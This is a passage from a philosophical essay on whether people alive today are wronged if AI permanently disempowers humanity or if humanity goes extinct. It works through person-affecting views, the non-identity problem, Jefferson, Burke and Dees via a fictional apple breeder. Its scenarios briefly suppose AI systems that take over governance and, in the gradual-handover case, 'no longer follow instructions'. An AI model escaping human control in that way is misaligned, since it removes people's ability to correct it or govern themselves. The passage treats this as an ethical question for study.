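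Sacrifice can support a claim even for people who have no project and don't know their descendants. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would wrong our forebears, even if everyone alive agreed to it and no later people existed to be wronged. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or income for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile.

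The argument relies on the idea that the worth of a sacrifice depends partly on the good that later comes of it. Suppose villagers spend their evenings for forty years digging a canal so that their grandchildren will have water. If the grandchildren fill it in for fun, the villagers have a grievance that a tourist who only admired the canal doesn't have, because the grandchildren have wasted the villagers' work.

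One objection is that continuing a project just because people have already put a lot into it is the sunk cost fallacy. Kaczmarek and Beard can accept this, since their point is about what the living owe to those who made the sacrifice. It is harder to say how long such an obligation lasts. The villagers gave the canal without asking whether anybody wanted it, and its benefits over three hundred years have surely far outweighed their effort. Claims like theirs seem strongest when little of the good people hoped for has yet come about.

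The sacrifice must also have been for something worthwhile. Soldiers who died defending slavery lost what they had fought for when it was abolished, but abolition didn't wrong them. Thompson's *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* discusses a nationalist version, in which people born into a nation inherit an obligation to continue their forebears' work because those forebears toiled and shed blood for it. Kaczmarek and Beard ask much less of people, since someone can avoid wasting what earlier people gave up without continuing whatever they were doing. The same article reports Annette Baier's view, which is closer to theirs. She thinks people who fail to pass on the public goods they inherited can be blamed for failing their forebears as well as for harming their descendants.

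The argument applies only partly to permanent disempowerment. Extinction ends every benefit that later people might have received from earlier sacrifices. In case C, the canal still carries water, and the vaccines that volunteers helped test still protect children. Sacrifices for health and prosperity may even do more good than in case A.

Sacrifices for self-government lose much more of their worth in case C. People went to prison for the vote and died to free their countries from foreign rule, and in case C nobody will ever benefit from self-government again. If a dictatorship falls after thirty years, later people can restore the self-government that others died for, but in case C the loss is permanent. Still, earlier generations did govern themselves, so these sacrifices become less worthwhile but not worthless. It will also often be hard to tell what a sacrifice was for. A soldier who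 died for his country may have wanted to keep it safe, or free, or both, and in case C it is still safe.

### Mara and her neighbour

Mara can appeal to all three grounds, but they don't give her equally good claims. Her love for her daughter gives her the weakest claim, and her work gives her the best one, provided that she was trying to start something for others to take further. Sacrifice strengthens that claim only if she gave something up for the orchard. She did if she turned down a better-paid job to keep the programme going for people who would come later, but she gave up little if she loved the work and wouldn't have done anything else. And if she made the sacrifice so that people would have good apples, it may not be wasted in C.

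Mara's neighbour is a retired bus driver who has no children and has never worked on anything meant to outlast him, but imagining case C dismays him as much as it does her. He might love a niece, but that gives him no stronger claim than Mara's love for her daughter gives her. His taxes have paid for schools that no child of his used, but that sacrifice was small and compulsory, and children in case C can still go to school. On Parfit's test, his hope that people will keep control of their future looks like the wish for the stranger's recovery, because it is a generous hope about other people's lives.

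Thompson's account gives him more. Suppose he buried his mother as she had asked, though it was inconvenient, and expects his own survivors to respect his wishes. He is then entitled to the same treatment, but he has few wishes about the future for anyone to respect. He could demand that nobody permanently give away people's power to run their own affairs. That seems to pass Thompson's test, since he would have accepted the same demand from earlier generations. Mara or anyone else could make this demand too, whatever they had done with their lives.

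But Thompson's claims arise within communities that already have institutions for making and honouring them, and humanity as a whole has very few such institutions. So the neighbour is better placed to make his demand of his own government, which he has helped support all his life, than of a company on another continent.

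## Does the complaint meet the test that a wrong must wrong someone?

On the person-affecting view, an act is wrong only if it wrongs some person. The people who will have to live in case C are the obvious ones to object to it, so Mara's complaint can look like a roundabout way of objecting. But it is surprisingly hard to show that the engineers behind C wrong the people born into it, and harder still to show that ending humanity wrongs people who are never born. These two difficulties are the usual person-affecting reasons for doubting that we owe the distant future much, and a complaint from the living has to avoid both.

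### Why future people may have nothing to complain about

In case B births stop, so the people who would have come later never exist. They have no lives that could have gone better, and they aren't there to miss anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy" but neutral about making happy people. Most of us think this way about families, and don't believe that a couple who stop at two children wrong the third child they could have had.

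People do exist in case C, but they aren't the people who would have existed in case A. Which child a couple has depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, so anything that changes whom people meet, or when they conceive, changes who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives the example of Erasmus, the European student exchange programme. The European Commission found that it may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely never have existed if their parents had stayed at home. AI systems capable of running a civilisation would change people's lives far more than a year abroad does.

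A woman born into case C in 2100 is comfortable but has no influence over anything that matters. If engineers had held back in 2026, her grandparents would probably never have met, and someone else would be alive instead, with more influence. Holding back would have done nothing for her. Since her life is well worth living, the engineers don't seem to have made anything worse for her. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit did more than anyone to make philosophers take seriously.

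Some people in case C can still complain. Suppose engineers release the systems in 2026, when Mara is 60, and she dies at 85. The loss then comes in 2061. Anyone over 35 then was already alive at the release and would have kept some influence without it, so they can complain in the ordinary way. Most of the younger people can't. If the loss came in 2150, nobody who lived through it would have been alive at the release, and perhaps none of them was worse off because of the release.

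Many people find this hard to believe, and an example from Parfit shows why. A woman learns that any child she conceives now will have a disability, but that if she waits two months she will have a child without one. Another woman's child will have the same disability unless she is treated in the months before she conceives. As Carter (2001) explains in *Can We Harm Future People?*, refusing treatment harms the child, who would have existed anyway, but refusing to wait harms nobody, because waiting would have produced a different child. Yet most people think refusing to wait is at least as bad. Carter adds that these intuitions may be unreliable, partly because prejudice against disabled people may influence them.

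One response is to loosen the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on a strong person-affecting view an act harms someone only if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. On a weak view, we look at what the act did to a person who actually exists, without comparing her life to never having existed. On the weak view, the woman born in 2100 could object that everyone is owed some say in how their society develops and that she has none. On the strong view she has no complaint, so a complaint from people alive today would add most there.

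### Who else might be owed something?

Thomas Schwartz drew the starkest conclusion from all this. Schwartz (1978), in *Obligations to posterity*, denied that we have any obligation to provide lasting benefits for our distant descendants. Partridge (1998), in *Should We Seek a Better Future?*, sets out his reasoning, which comes to this:

1. We are obliged to adopt a policy only if we owe it to someone, so that failing to adopt it would wrong that person.
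2. Within a few generations (Schwartz says six), everyone affected by our failure to adopt it will be someone who would not have existed if we had.
3. So our failure makes none of them worse off, and we don't owe the policy to any of them.

Schwartz (1979), in *Welfare Judgments and Future Generations*, applied the argument to any policy that requires a sacrifice from us and benefits remote generations, and questioned whether such policies could be justified. He also considered whether a future society could be worse off even if none of its members were. According to Carter, he answered that we have no ethical grounds for preferring what is better for something called a society but better for no person.

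Partridge accepts that we owe these policies to no particular descendant but denies that we therefore have no obligation to adopt them. He says people shouldn't leave broken glass on a beach, even though nobody can name the person who would have stepped on it. Americans can also blame the framers of their Constitution for not abolishing slavery, although a different decision in 1787 would have meant that none of today's Americans existed. He thinks Schwartz needs the further premise that every obligation is an obligation to benefit, or not to harm, particular people, and he rejects that premise.

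But someone who accepts that premise can still resist Schwartz's conclusion. Even if we don't owe a policy to any of our distant descendants, we might owe it to people alive now who want humanity to have a decent future and have built their lives around that hope. Schwartz's own first step requires only that we owe the policy to somebody, whether a descendant or a contemporary. So the duty may concern posterity but be owed to the living. *An attack on the social discount rate* includes a similar proposal, that concern for posterity is in our own interests and those of our contemporaries, because many of the interests we value most are directed at the world and not at our own satisfaction.

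Other writers have tried to rebuild an obligation to later people. Howarth rejects Schwartz's argument and thinks standards of fair distribution among contemporaries can extend to later generations. One can picture this as a chain in which each generation owes its living children a fair share, including the means to do the same for their own children. If so, Mara's generation might owe her daughter a society that her daughter could hand on, but the complaint would then be her daughter's rather than Mara's.

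Carter argues that Schwartz treats everyone alive as though they acted as a single person. In one example, Andrea, Ben and Clara all pollute. If all three stopped, none of the people who will actually live in the distant future would exist. But if only Clara stopped, some of those people would still exist and would have cleaner air, so Clara harms them by polluting. In another example, workers bury a leaky container of nuclear waste at one site when they could have used another thirty miles away, and centuries later the waste kills someone. Carter thinks it very unlikely that the choice of site affected whether this person was born.

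Partridge replied that this misses the essential point, and his examples suggest why. A father who stops to read the news before bed almost certainly conceives a different child. If so, thirty extra miles on a lorry could change who is born several generations later. Carter may be right about decisions made shortly before the harm, such as leaving out a safeguard a year before a system fails, but he is less persuasive about the decision to build such systems at all.

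### A complainant who already exists

Mara's complaint avoids both difficulties. She exists, so she isn't asking anyone to feel sorry for a merely possible person. She was 60 when the engineers acted, so their decision can't have affected whether she was conceived. She exists in both case A and case C, so even on the strong view we can ask whether her life goes worse in one than in the other.

Her hope also doesn't depend on who her successors are. She wants whoever breeds apples in the valley in 2090 to be able to decide what to breed. It would be confused for her to want a particular great-grandson to take over the orchard, since he will probably exist in only one of the two cases. In case A the breeders might be Ana and Tomas. In case C the people living in the valley might be Ruth and Wei, who would never have been born in A. Case C makes neither of them worse off, but Mara's hope is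 fulfilled in A and fails in C.

Partridge gives an example that applies here, though he uses it to show that obligations needn't be to particular individuals. Charles sets up a college fund for all his children, including any he may have later. His daughter Joan is born afterwards. If he had stopped for a drink on the way to the bank, a different child would have been born instead, with an equal claim on the fund. Suppose a thief empties the account before Charles has any more children. Whatever we say about the later children, the thief has wrecked Charles's plan for them, and Charles exists whichever children he goes on to have.

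This way around the non-identity problem works only for people whose existence doesn't depend on the decision they object to. A breeder born in 2040 might have the same hopes as Mara, but if she owes her existence to the release of the systems, she can't say her life would have gone better without it. So the complaint belongs mainly to people already alive when the decision is made. If the decision is made now, that means about eight billion people, including babies who haven't yet formed any hopes for posterity. The breeder born in 2040 can complain if engineers make another such decision in 2070.

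The exact wording of the test also determines whether the dead count. Philosophers often state the person-affecting view as a requirement that a wrong act harm someone who *does or will* exist. Mara meets this requirement if the engineers act during her lifetime. If they act a week after her funeral, it excludes her, even if her hopes and what happens to her orchard are the same. Anyone who thinks a person's interests can be set back after her death has reason to include people who did exist too.

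### Four reasons against extinction, and perhaps a fifth

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns does count the losses of people alive today. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on personal grounds, any principle allowing it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, identify two restrictions on these grounds. The grounds must be some individual's reasons for objecting, and they can't appeal to the value of something in itself.

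In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
- It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that the only reasons a contractualist can accept are pain or death, and psychological trauma. If the loss of civilisation is bad simply because civilisation is valuable, that is an impersonal reason, which Scanlon's theory excludes.

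She argues against counting the unborn on the grounds that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account, and that a principle which lets us not create someone leaves nobody to bear the burden of it. A possible person has no interest in existing, because someone must exist to have any interests. She also worries that if possible people could object to not being created, their objections might rule out almost everything we do, since almost everything we do prevents somebody from being born. On her view, humanity could die out without anyone acting wrongly, provided this had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive.

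Finneron-Burns's four reasons don't include a defeated stake in posterity. Mara dies peacefully and never hears about C, so she suffers no pain, early death or trauma. But Finneron-Burns's argument that we can't wrong people who never exist doesn't apply to Mara, who did exist and had interests that somebody could have taken into account. So Finneron-Burns could consistently add a fifth reason, that extinction or permanent disempowerment defeats projects around which people have built their lives.

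The new reason would have to be Mara's own. "Apple breeding will end" is impersonal, since a stranger could offer it just as easily, but "I gave thirty years to something that other people were meant to continue, and now nobody can" is personal. Finneron-Burns's list presumably includes painless death, which helps Mara's case because someone who dies in her sleep doesn't feel the loss. Finneron-Burns could reply, as Fabre does, that death at least prevents future experiences. Contractualism can't settle this without a view of what counts as a burden.

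Adding the fifth reason, Mara's, would make more difference to C than to most kinds of extinction. If a catastrophe killed everyone, billions of people would already have an obvious complaint. In C, nobody need die or suffer, and people might get used to the change without much distress, so the original list might contain hardly any reason to object to a sufficiently comfortable permanent disempowerment. But even if Mara's reason is admissible, other people's reasons could outweigh it. Someone with a fatal illness, for example, might reasonably reject a principle that protected her hopes by delaying the AI systems that could cure him.

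### Claims for the unborn, or value in humanity itself

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we can wrong possible people by failing to do something that would have been good for them, even though we impose no burden on them. They agree that it's a mistake to treat not existing as though it were a poor life. If it were, everyone who was never born could object to any principle we followed, and no principle would survive. They appeal instead to Parfit's last paper, which argued that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. The relevant reasons are those the person has in the outcome where she exists and is glad of it.

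They also answer the worry that the claims of possible people would outweigh everyone else's. Improving an existing person's life may give rise to a different and stronger kind of claim than bringing someone into existence. We could then give priority to a patient who needs surgery over the great number of people we might create.

Parfit held that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. This principle would apply to C as well as to extinction. Suppose that future people would have lives worth 10 in case A, and that the different people in case C have lives worth 8 because they lack any real influence. Nobody in C is worse off than she would have been, but C benefits people less. If influence is good for those who have it, this would solve the non-identity problem without relying on Mara.

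It is hard to say to whom we owe the justification. If we choose C, the people who miss out are those who would have lived in A, and they never exist. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why we shouldn't owe them a justification anyway. But they acknowledge that a contractualist may legitimately deny that potential people have claims, and that their arguments couldn't force her to change her mind. Such a contractualist can more easily accept Mara's complaint because Mara is an ordinary claimant.

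Johann Frick, another contractualist, locates the wrongness of extinction in what it means for humanity as a whole, not in its impact on any individual, according to Beard and Kaczmarek. He thinks humanity has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. He also thinks that adding happy people doesn't in itself make the world better, and he supports this with an example from the philosopher John Broome. When governments decide how much to spend on road safety, they ignore the well-being of all the descendants of the people they save, although it would far exceed the well-being of those people themselves. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that governments ignore it simply because they know so little about those descendants.

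If Frick is right, extinction can be wrong without a victim, and Mara can object to it without having a complaint. But his view gives less guidance about C. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Frick as holding that humanity is an existing thing of value that we have reason to conserve. If humanity is valuable simply because there are human beings, their keepers in C conserve that value, as a zoo can conserve tigers, perhaps for longer than human beings would have managed on their own. Frick's view counts against C only if humanity is valuable partly because human beings direct their own history, in which case C destroys much of what matters.

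The two views can both be true. Someone who burns a great painting may destroy something valuable in itself and also wrong its owner. Frick's view conflicts only with the claim that we need Mara to explain why losing the future would be wrong.

### Does her stake matter only because the future does?

Mara wants successors because she thinks it matters that people can go on making their own decisions, not so that she can feel successful. A critic could reply that her complaint depends entirely on the value of the future itself. If the future matters anyway, we should protect it for that reason, and her complaint adds nothing. If it doesn't matter, her worry rests on a mistake, and we needn't protect her from the results.

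A project can matter to a person's life without mattering much to the world. If a man spends twenty years making a model of his home town out of matchsticks, anyone who smashes it wrongs him, even though the world would get on well without it. Mara's work has to be worth her while, but it doesn't have to be important from an impartial point of view. Her complaint also isn't redundant if the future matters for other reasons. An arsonist who burns down a historic house wrongs the family who lived there as well as depriving the public of something.

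The objection is stronger against people whose concern for the future is entirely general. Someone might hope humanity flourishes only because she believes the universe should contain as much happiness as possible, and she might drop the hope if she changed her mind about that. The failure of this hope is hard to distinguish from the stranger on the train failing to recover. The objection is weaker against Mara because the future of the orchard is part of what she was doing with her own life.

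### Is Mara the wrong victim?

Mara's complaint may seem to miss the point, like an objection to slavery on the grounds that it upset abolitionists. Slavery did upset them, but that is not the main reason it was wrong. Likewise, if something is wrong with case C, surely it concerns the people who live without influence, and if something is wrong with case B, it concerns the people who never live at all.

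Jeff McMahan thinks human extinction would be the worst practically possible outcome, and in a 2024 paper he looks to future people to explain why. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) examines his argument, which uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. In the case, everyone can take a pill that makes life better for all existing people but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have a well-being of 10 with the pill and 8 without it, but without it a great many later people would also have good lives. McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse. Since it is better for everyone who exists, he concludes that it must be worse because of the people who would never exist, which would make them the victims rather than Mara.

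Roberts agrees with McMahan that possible people matter morally and that a good life benefits the person who has it. But she thinks he also needs to show that missing out on existence counts against the outcome in which someone misses out. She suggests that a loss counts only if the person who suffers it does or will exist in that outcome. This would explain why it seems wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one, since the miserable child exists in the outcome where he suffers but the happy child never exists in the outcome where she misses out. Roberts claims only that this view is credible, but that is enough to leave McMahan's explanation incomplete.

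McMahan has another argument against treating the two children differently. He imagines settling a distant planet where most inhabitants will have good lives and a much smaller number will have terrible ones. If good lives don't count in favour of settlement but terrible ones count against it, it seems we must not settle the planet, which is hard to believe. Roberts replies that settlement can be permissible because each possible settler has a very good chance of a good life, much as a parent may take a risk for a child when the odds are good enough. She admits that the resulting world could still be worse than one where nobody settled the planet. People who already share her intuitions will find that admission more satisfactory than McMahan will.

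Roberts proposes that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for some person who does or will exist in it than an available alternative would be. Mara exists in C, so her complaint meets this test if the defeat of her hopes makes her life go worse. Roberts isn't discussing hopes of this kind, but her reason for excluding people who never exist doesn't apply to Mara.

Glover's pill also shows that Mara's complaint can't explain everything people feel about extinction. Roberts remarks that it is hard to imagine how a pill that stops people having babies could be better for them. If people also have a stake in posterity, the pill's other benefits would have to outweigh losing that too. Perhaps the increase from 8 to 10 comes from adding 5 to each life and taking away 3. Anyone who still finds it terrible for everyone to take the pill can't be thinking mainly of the living,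 since they gain overall and chose to take it.

The best reply to the objection is that Mara never claimed to be the only or main victim. In case C, people who had influence and lost it have a more direct complaint than hers. On the weak person-affecting view, people born afterwards may have one too. But on the strong view, if the loss comes long after the decision that caused it, the people who live through it may have no complaint. Someone who accepts this can't dismiss Mara as the wrong victim, because they have no other victim to name.

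Her complaint also avoids a dilemma that McMahan leaves unresolved. If we have only a weak reason to create people with good lives, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If we have a strong one, we should probably have far more children than most of us would accept. Mara's objection to the end of humanity doesn't depend on how strong our reason to create people is, so someone could accept it without thinking that a childless couple have wronged the children they might have had.

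### What if people stop caring?

If the complaint depends on what living people want, it seems to disappear when they stop caring about humanity's future. This way of protecting the future therefore looks alarmingly easy to get around. A company planning to build the systems that lead to C could campaign to persuade everyone that posterity isn't worth worrying about, or wait for a generation that is happy to let machines decide everything.

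Part of this is unobjectionable. If Mara thinks it over at 70 and decides she no longer minds who runs the orchard, she has let other people off, just as a lender can forgive a debt. But if the company's campaign relies on deceiving people or making them too distracted to care, it has wronged them by manipulating them. On Luper's view, losing a desire in a way you would have opposed doesn't cancel it. If the dead can have complaints, a new generation's indifference doesn't cancel Mara's complaint either, because she never changed her mind.

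The objection is right that the complaint gives no reason to prevent permanent disempowerment in a world where nobody has ever had a stake in posterity. Anyone who believes disempowerment would still be wrong there must rely on another argument, such as Frick's view or what later people are owed on the weak view. But this doesn't count against the complaint in a world where many people do care about posterity, just as the possibility of a world without promises doesn't show that nobody should keep one.

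### Experiences or preferences

The person-affecting view requires a victim, but what makes things worse for her depends on the accompanying theory of well-being. People who call their view "person-affecting" often don't state that theory. Here is how the main versions treat Mara and her neighbour, the retired bus driver who has no project but hopes that people will keep control of their future.

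| What can make things worse for a person | Mara, if she never finds out | Her neighbour, if he never finds out | Either of them, if told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her experiences | No complaint about C | No complaint about C | Can complain about the distress |
| The failure of any of her preferences | Has a complaint | Has a complaint | Has a complaint |
| The failure of preferences about her own life | Has a complaint if she meant others to take her work further | No complaint about C | Can at least complain about the distress |

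The most plausible version of the test that admits Mara's complaint counts only preferences about one's own life, since counting every preference would admit far too much. Under an experience-based version, if Mara never finds out, she can complain only about the risks during her lifetime.

A person can accept that a wrong must wrong someone and still take into account what happens after everyone now alive has died. The principle rules this out only if experience alone makes a life go better or worse, or if nobody now alive has a stake in what comes later.

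The neighbour may still have a claim even if C doesn't make his life worse. For an act to be wrong, some versions of the view require that it *harm* somebody, and others only that it *wrong* somebody. A harm-based version wouldn't support his claim in that case, but a version based on wronging allows the demand that Thompson's account lets him make.

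## How much say may the living claim over later generations?

Mara and her neighbour are both making demands about a time when other people will be alive. A critic can accept everything so far and still deny that they have a right to make those demands. Every generation disappoints the one before it, and if disappointment were enough to justify a complaint, the dead could complain about almost everything the living do.

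Suppose a medieval mason gives thirty years to a cathedral that his grandfather's generation began and his grandchildren's will finish. He turns down easier work, trains apprentices and wants people to worship there until the end of the world. Today the cathedral sells tickets, and most people in the town never pray. The mason seems to be in the same position as Mara. He built his life around work that others were meant to continue, he made sacrifices for it, and he existed long before anyone let him down. If Mara has a complaint about losing the future she wanted, he seems to have one against later generations for becoming secular, and hardly anyone believes he does.

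His case isn't unusual, because values change a great deal over the centuries. Wilhelm (2012), in *Janna Thompson*, a review of her book on justice between generations, reports this as one of Thompson's reasons for doubting that generations could be parties to a contract. We can't know what distant people will care about, and their values may only vaguely resemble ours.

A defender of Mara can separate harm from wrong. Perhaps the mason's life did turn out worse than he hoped, but that doesn't mean anyone owed him a Christian town. Thompson allows for this in *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity*, saying that people can make unfair or unrealistic demands of their successors and that even reasonable demands need not always be met. But the defender still has to explain why Mara's demand is reasonable when the mason's isn't.

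### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it for a time but doesn't own it. He argued that if a man could load his land with debts that outlived him, he could use up its produce for generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of a whole generation. He calculated from a French mortality table that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that no debt, law or constitution could rightfully bind a people for longer than that.

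Jefferson's claim that the dead have "neither powers nor rights" over the earth seems to defeat Mara's complaint. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, reports that many critics think charitable foundations that spend a dead donor's money according to his instructions unfairly privilege the interests of the dead. They could say the same of Mara if she left money on condition that the valley grew apples for ever.

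But Mara's complaint about case C doesn't require anybody to grow apples. The people who release the systems are the ones who bind their successors in case C, and they decide permanently who will govern, not just for nineteen years. Jefferson compared generations to independent nations, and a nation that installed a permanent government over its neighbour would have conquered it, even if that government behaved kindly.

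One of his examples comes close to case C. He imagined that Louis XV's generation borrowed a fortune from lenders in Genoa, spent it on eating and drinking, and left later French people to pay the interest for ever. He said they would not be obliged to pay. A generation that gave up control in return for comfort would resemble those borrowers, although its descendants would share the comfort. Those descendants would be worse off in one respect, because they couldn't refuse their rulers as the French could refuse to pay Genoa.

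Jefferson also considered the reply that a permanent law does no harm as long as later people can repeal it. He thought the power of repeal "is not an equivalent", because people can't easily assemble, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A formal right to change a law is not enough if people can't really use it. So if people in case C kept their parliaments and elections but their votes made no difference, they would have lost what Jefferson wanted to protect.

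He gives Mara no claim of her own, though, because the right he defends belongs to the later people. His view helps her only by showing that she can object to case C without trying to control those people after her death. Madison gave the dead a stronger claim. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he replied that improvements made by the dead create a debt for the living who benefit from them. That may be right, but it leaves open how the living should repay the debt. People who enjoy Mara's apples might owe her gratitude, but it is hard to see why they would have to agree with her about what to plant next.

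### Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke published the best-known opposing view a year after Jefferson's letter. He called society a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because even several generations could not achieve its aims. He also thought that traditions contain "the collected reason of ages" and that discarding them is dangerous. Thomas Paine answered that the dead and the unborn are "nonentities" who can never meet, and asked what obligation could exist between them.

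Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, tries to make sense of Burke's idea without his reverence for tradition. He admits that the partnership can't literally be a contract, since nobody agreed to it and wrongdoers are never around when those they wronged would make a claim. He compares it to a marriage rather than a business partnership. Doctors who share a practice will dissolve it when it stops serving their purposes, but a married couple may stay committed to supporting each other even as their purposes change completely. That commitment lets each of them take on long projects that would otherwise be too risky.

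Dees's main principle is that no generation should impose an obligation on another that it wouldn't accept itself. This answers much of the mason's complaint. He can't fairly demand that his successors keep his religion for ever unless he would have accepted the same demand from his own forebears. Some of his distant forebears were pagans, and he is a Christian because people were free to give up their ancestors' beliefs.

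Dees thinks that later people don't have to continue a tradition, since that would let others dictate their lives. They only have to take it into account. They should drop a morally sound tradition only after deliberately weighing what they would lose, rather than just letting it lapse. They don't owe even this to traditions that promote bad values. One of Dees's ancestors served in the Confederate Texas Cavalry, and he thinks he has no reason to carry on any tradition that might have come down from that ancestor.

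So on Dees's view the mason may have a small complaint if people stopped going to church without ever thinking about it. That seems too strict as a general rule. Most songs, recipes and festivals disappear because people gradually stop bothering with them, and this doesn't wrong the dead, even if nobody thought about it first. The rule is more convincing for losses that later people couldn't reverse.

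It also gives Mara less than she might expect. Dees says that a practice only one generation old isn't a tradition, so later people need no special reason to drop it. If Mara started the orchard programme herself, her successors have very little obligation to continue it. Self-government has a much longer history, and Dees thinks a society's continued existence is among the biggest projects people want their descendants to carry on. But he has particular nations in mind, and says he isn't yet thinking of the whole world as a partnership.

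### The old buildings

In a chapter extracted by the University of Notre Dame, Thompson discusses a case in which one generation uses its freedom at the expense of the next. Past generations of a city spent a lot of money and effort preserving its early buildings, and made clear that they wanted later generations to inherit them. Most people now would prefer housing and shopping malls, so the council demolishes the buildings with overwhelming public support. They are all gone by the time the next generation grows up.

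Thompson thinks destroying heritage may harm the next generation, who lose the chance to value and look after it. If heritage is good for people, she says, destroying it harms them even if they don't suffer without it. However, *The Basic Obligation to Not Destroy Heritage* (2024), a King's College London dissertation, argues that neither harm nor the rights of predecessors can account for our basic obligation not to destroy heritage.

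Something very similar happened in Melbourne. The city had many Victorian buildings from the gold rush, but by the 1956 Olympics it was embarrassed by them, and it knocked many of them down over the next two decades (Langford 2026, *Urban Preservation*). The Federal Hotel, built in 1888 with more than 500 rooms, was demolished in 1973 to make way for an office tower. Langford feels betrayed by the people who allowed this. But he finds the case for substantial demolition very strong, given property rights, the needs of the building trade and better use of the city's trains and trams, and he ends up regretting the loss of about six buildings.

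Ordinary change often destroys things permanently, and the Federal Hotel, for example, is never coming back. This makes it hard to draw a simple line between ordinary change and permanent loss. If every irreversible loss gave earlier people a complaint, Mara's successors would wrong her by letting an old apple variety die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people presumably don't violate the rights of later generations even when they fail to keep up valuable parts of their way of life.

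But Melbourne's people kept the power to decide what to do with their city. Langford says the demolitions provoked a preservation movement, which saved quite a bit of what was left. The council took away some of later residents' options, but those residents could still choose among the rest, and they chose differently from their parents. In case C, nobody could start such a movement, or at least it could succeed only by persuading the rulers.

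### Choosing differently and being unable to choose

The best reply to the critic is that the living may object to an act that permanently takes away later people's ability to run their own affairs, but not to what later people do with that ability. The mason's descendants made up their own minds about God, whereas Mara's successors in case C can't decide anything that matters much.

Dees gives an example of how much can change without crossing this line. French-speaking culture in Quebec once centred on the Catholic Church and large farming families. The culture became more urban and cosmopolitan after French speakers took over the provincial government, but Quebecers went on thinking of themselves as the same people. A devout farmer who died in 1900 might be horrified by modern Montreal, but on this reply he has no complaint, because Quebecers themselves changed Quebec.

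Thompson's account supports a similar conclusion. Wilhelm reports that Thompson's book applies it to relations between countries. On this view, a country commits an injustice if it exploits or damages another so badly that the other's people can no longer maintain the relationships between generations that they value. People who lose interest in one of their own old customs do not commit this injustice, because they have not made such relationships impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related duty not to wilfully destroy the social practices that allow people to pursue projects reaching into the future. The living owe this duty to their predecessors and to one another, though later people benefit from it.

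The reply therefore leaves us with a stake in whether later people can decide how they live, but not in whether they share our religion, speak our language, admire our art or agree with our politics. A suffragist keeps most of her claim because she wanted women to take part in government, while a missionary loses his because he wanted others to share his religion. A woman who teaches a minority language to children has no complaint if they grow up and stop speaking it, although she could object if somebody banned it. Mara keeps her claim about who makes the decisions, but has no claim to have later people go on breeding apples.

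This is a real drawback, because many people care far more about their values than about later people's freedom. The mason might well prefer a world where kind machines keep everyone devout to a free one where the cathedral is a museum. Scheffler, too, thinks people want their values to survive, not just human beings. A defender has to say that the hope for self-government counts because it is the hope a generation can consistently ask others to respect. She can't say that people hold it more strongly, since often they don't. Each generation has used its freedom to depart from what its parents wanted, so it can't reasonably deny the next generation the same freedom.

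A critic could object that self-government is just another currently popular value, and that Mara is imposing it just as the mason would impose his faith. The objection has some force. But Mara's demand would still let later people be devout or secular, and leave nearly every decision to machines, as long as they could take those decisions back. It only forbids them to give that power away on behalf of everyone who comes after them.

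### Giving up control a little at a time

The line is harder to draw if people lose their influence gradually, as in the scenarios Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose that after Mara's death the growers in the valley let AI software choose which seedlings to keep, because it chooses better than they do. They stop training breeders when nobody applies for the course. Their association lets the software set its budget, and the county does the same with land and water. By 2061 nobody knows how to run any of it, and the systems no longer follow instructions. Every step was voluntary, and for years people could have reversed the process.

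These people chose software for the seedlings and later for the budget, but nobody chose to be powerless. So they didn't simply choose differently from Mara, as the people who stopped going to church did. Dees's distinction between making a conscious choice and letting something slide was too strict for folk songs, but it seems right here because later people can't reverse this loss. The steps may also have been less voluntary than they looked, if a grower who kept human breeders would have gone bankrupt.

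Jefferson's remarks about repeal help to show when people have lost the ability to choose. If the growers still have a legal right to dismiss the software but no longer have anyone who can breed trees, they can hardly use that right. The ability to choose is therefore a matter of degree, and people may not be able to tell which step was decisive, so someone in 2055 could honestly believe that everything was still reversible.

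The reply still describes what has gone wrong, because at the end people can't choose. It works less well as an accusation, because nobody in the valley wilfully destroyed anything. Mara may have bought an early version of the software herself, and if so she can hardly blame others for taking similar steps. Her complaint is strongest against those who knew that a step couldn't be undone and hid that fact, or who could easily have kept a way to reverse it but didn't.

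Things are different if the last step is deliberate. Suppose the whole country votes in 2061 to hand over control permanently, knowing exactly what this means, and ninety per cent are in favour. Now free people have chosen, and Mara's demand would restrict them. On Jefferson's principle they may bind themselves but not the people born later, so they have no authority to make the arrangement permanent. They could vote for the same arrangement with a real chance to end it every nineteen years. If they refuse even that, they are denying later generations the kind of choice they have just made.

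### If later people are content

Suppose people born into case C are happy with it. They know how they are governed, find the politics in old films exhausting, and would say no if asked whether they wanted control back.

Arguably, this cancels the complaint. Mara wanted later people to run their own affairs for their own sake, but they don't want to. If she can't object when her successors plant pears, it seems odd for her to object when they are glad not to have to decide. Jefferson said that the earth belongs to the living, and these later people are now the living. Insisting that they should have had a power they don't miss looks like the mason insisting that people should pray.

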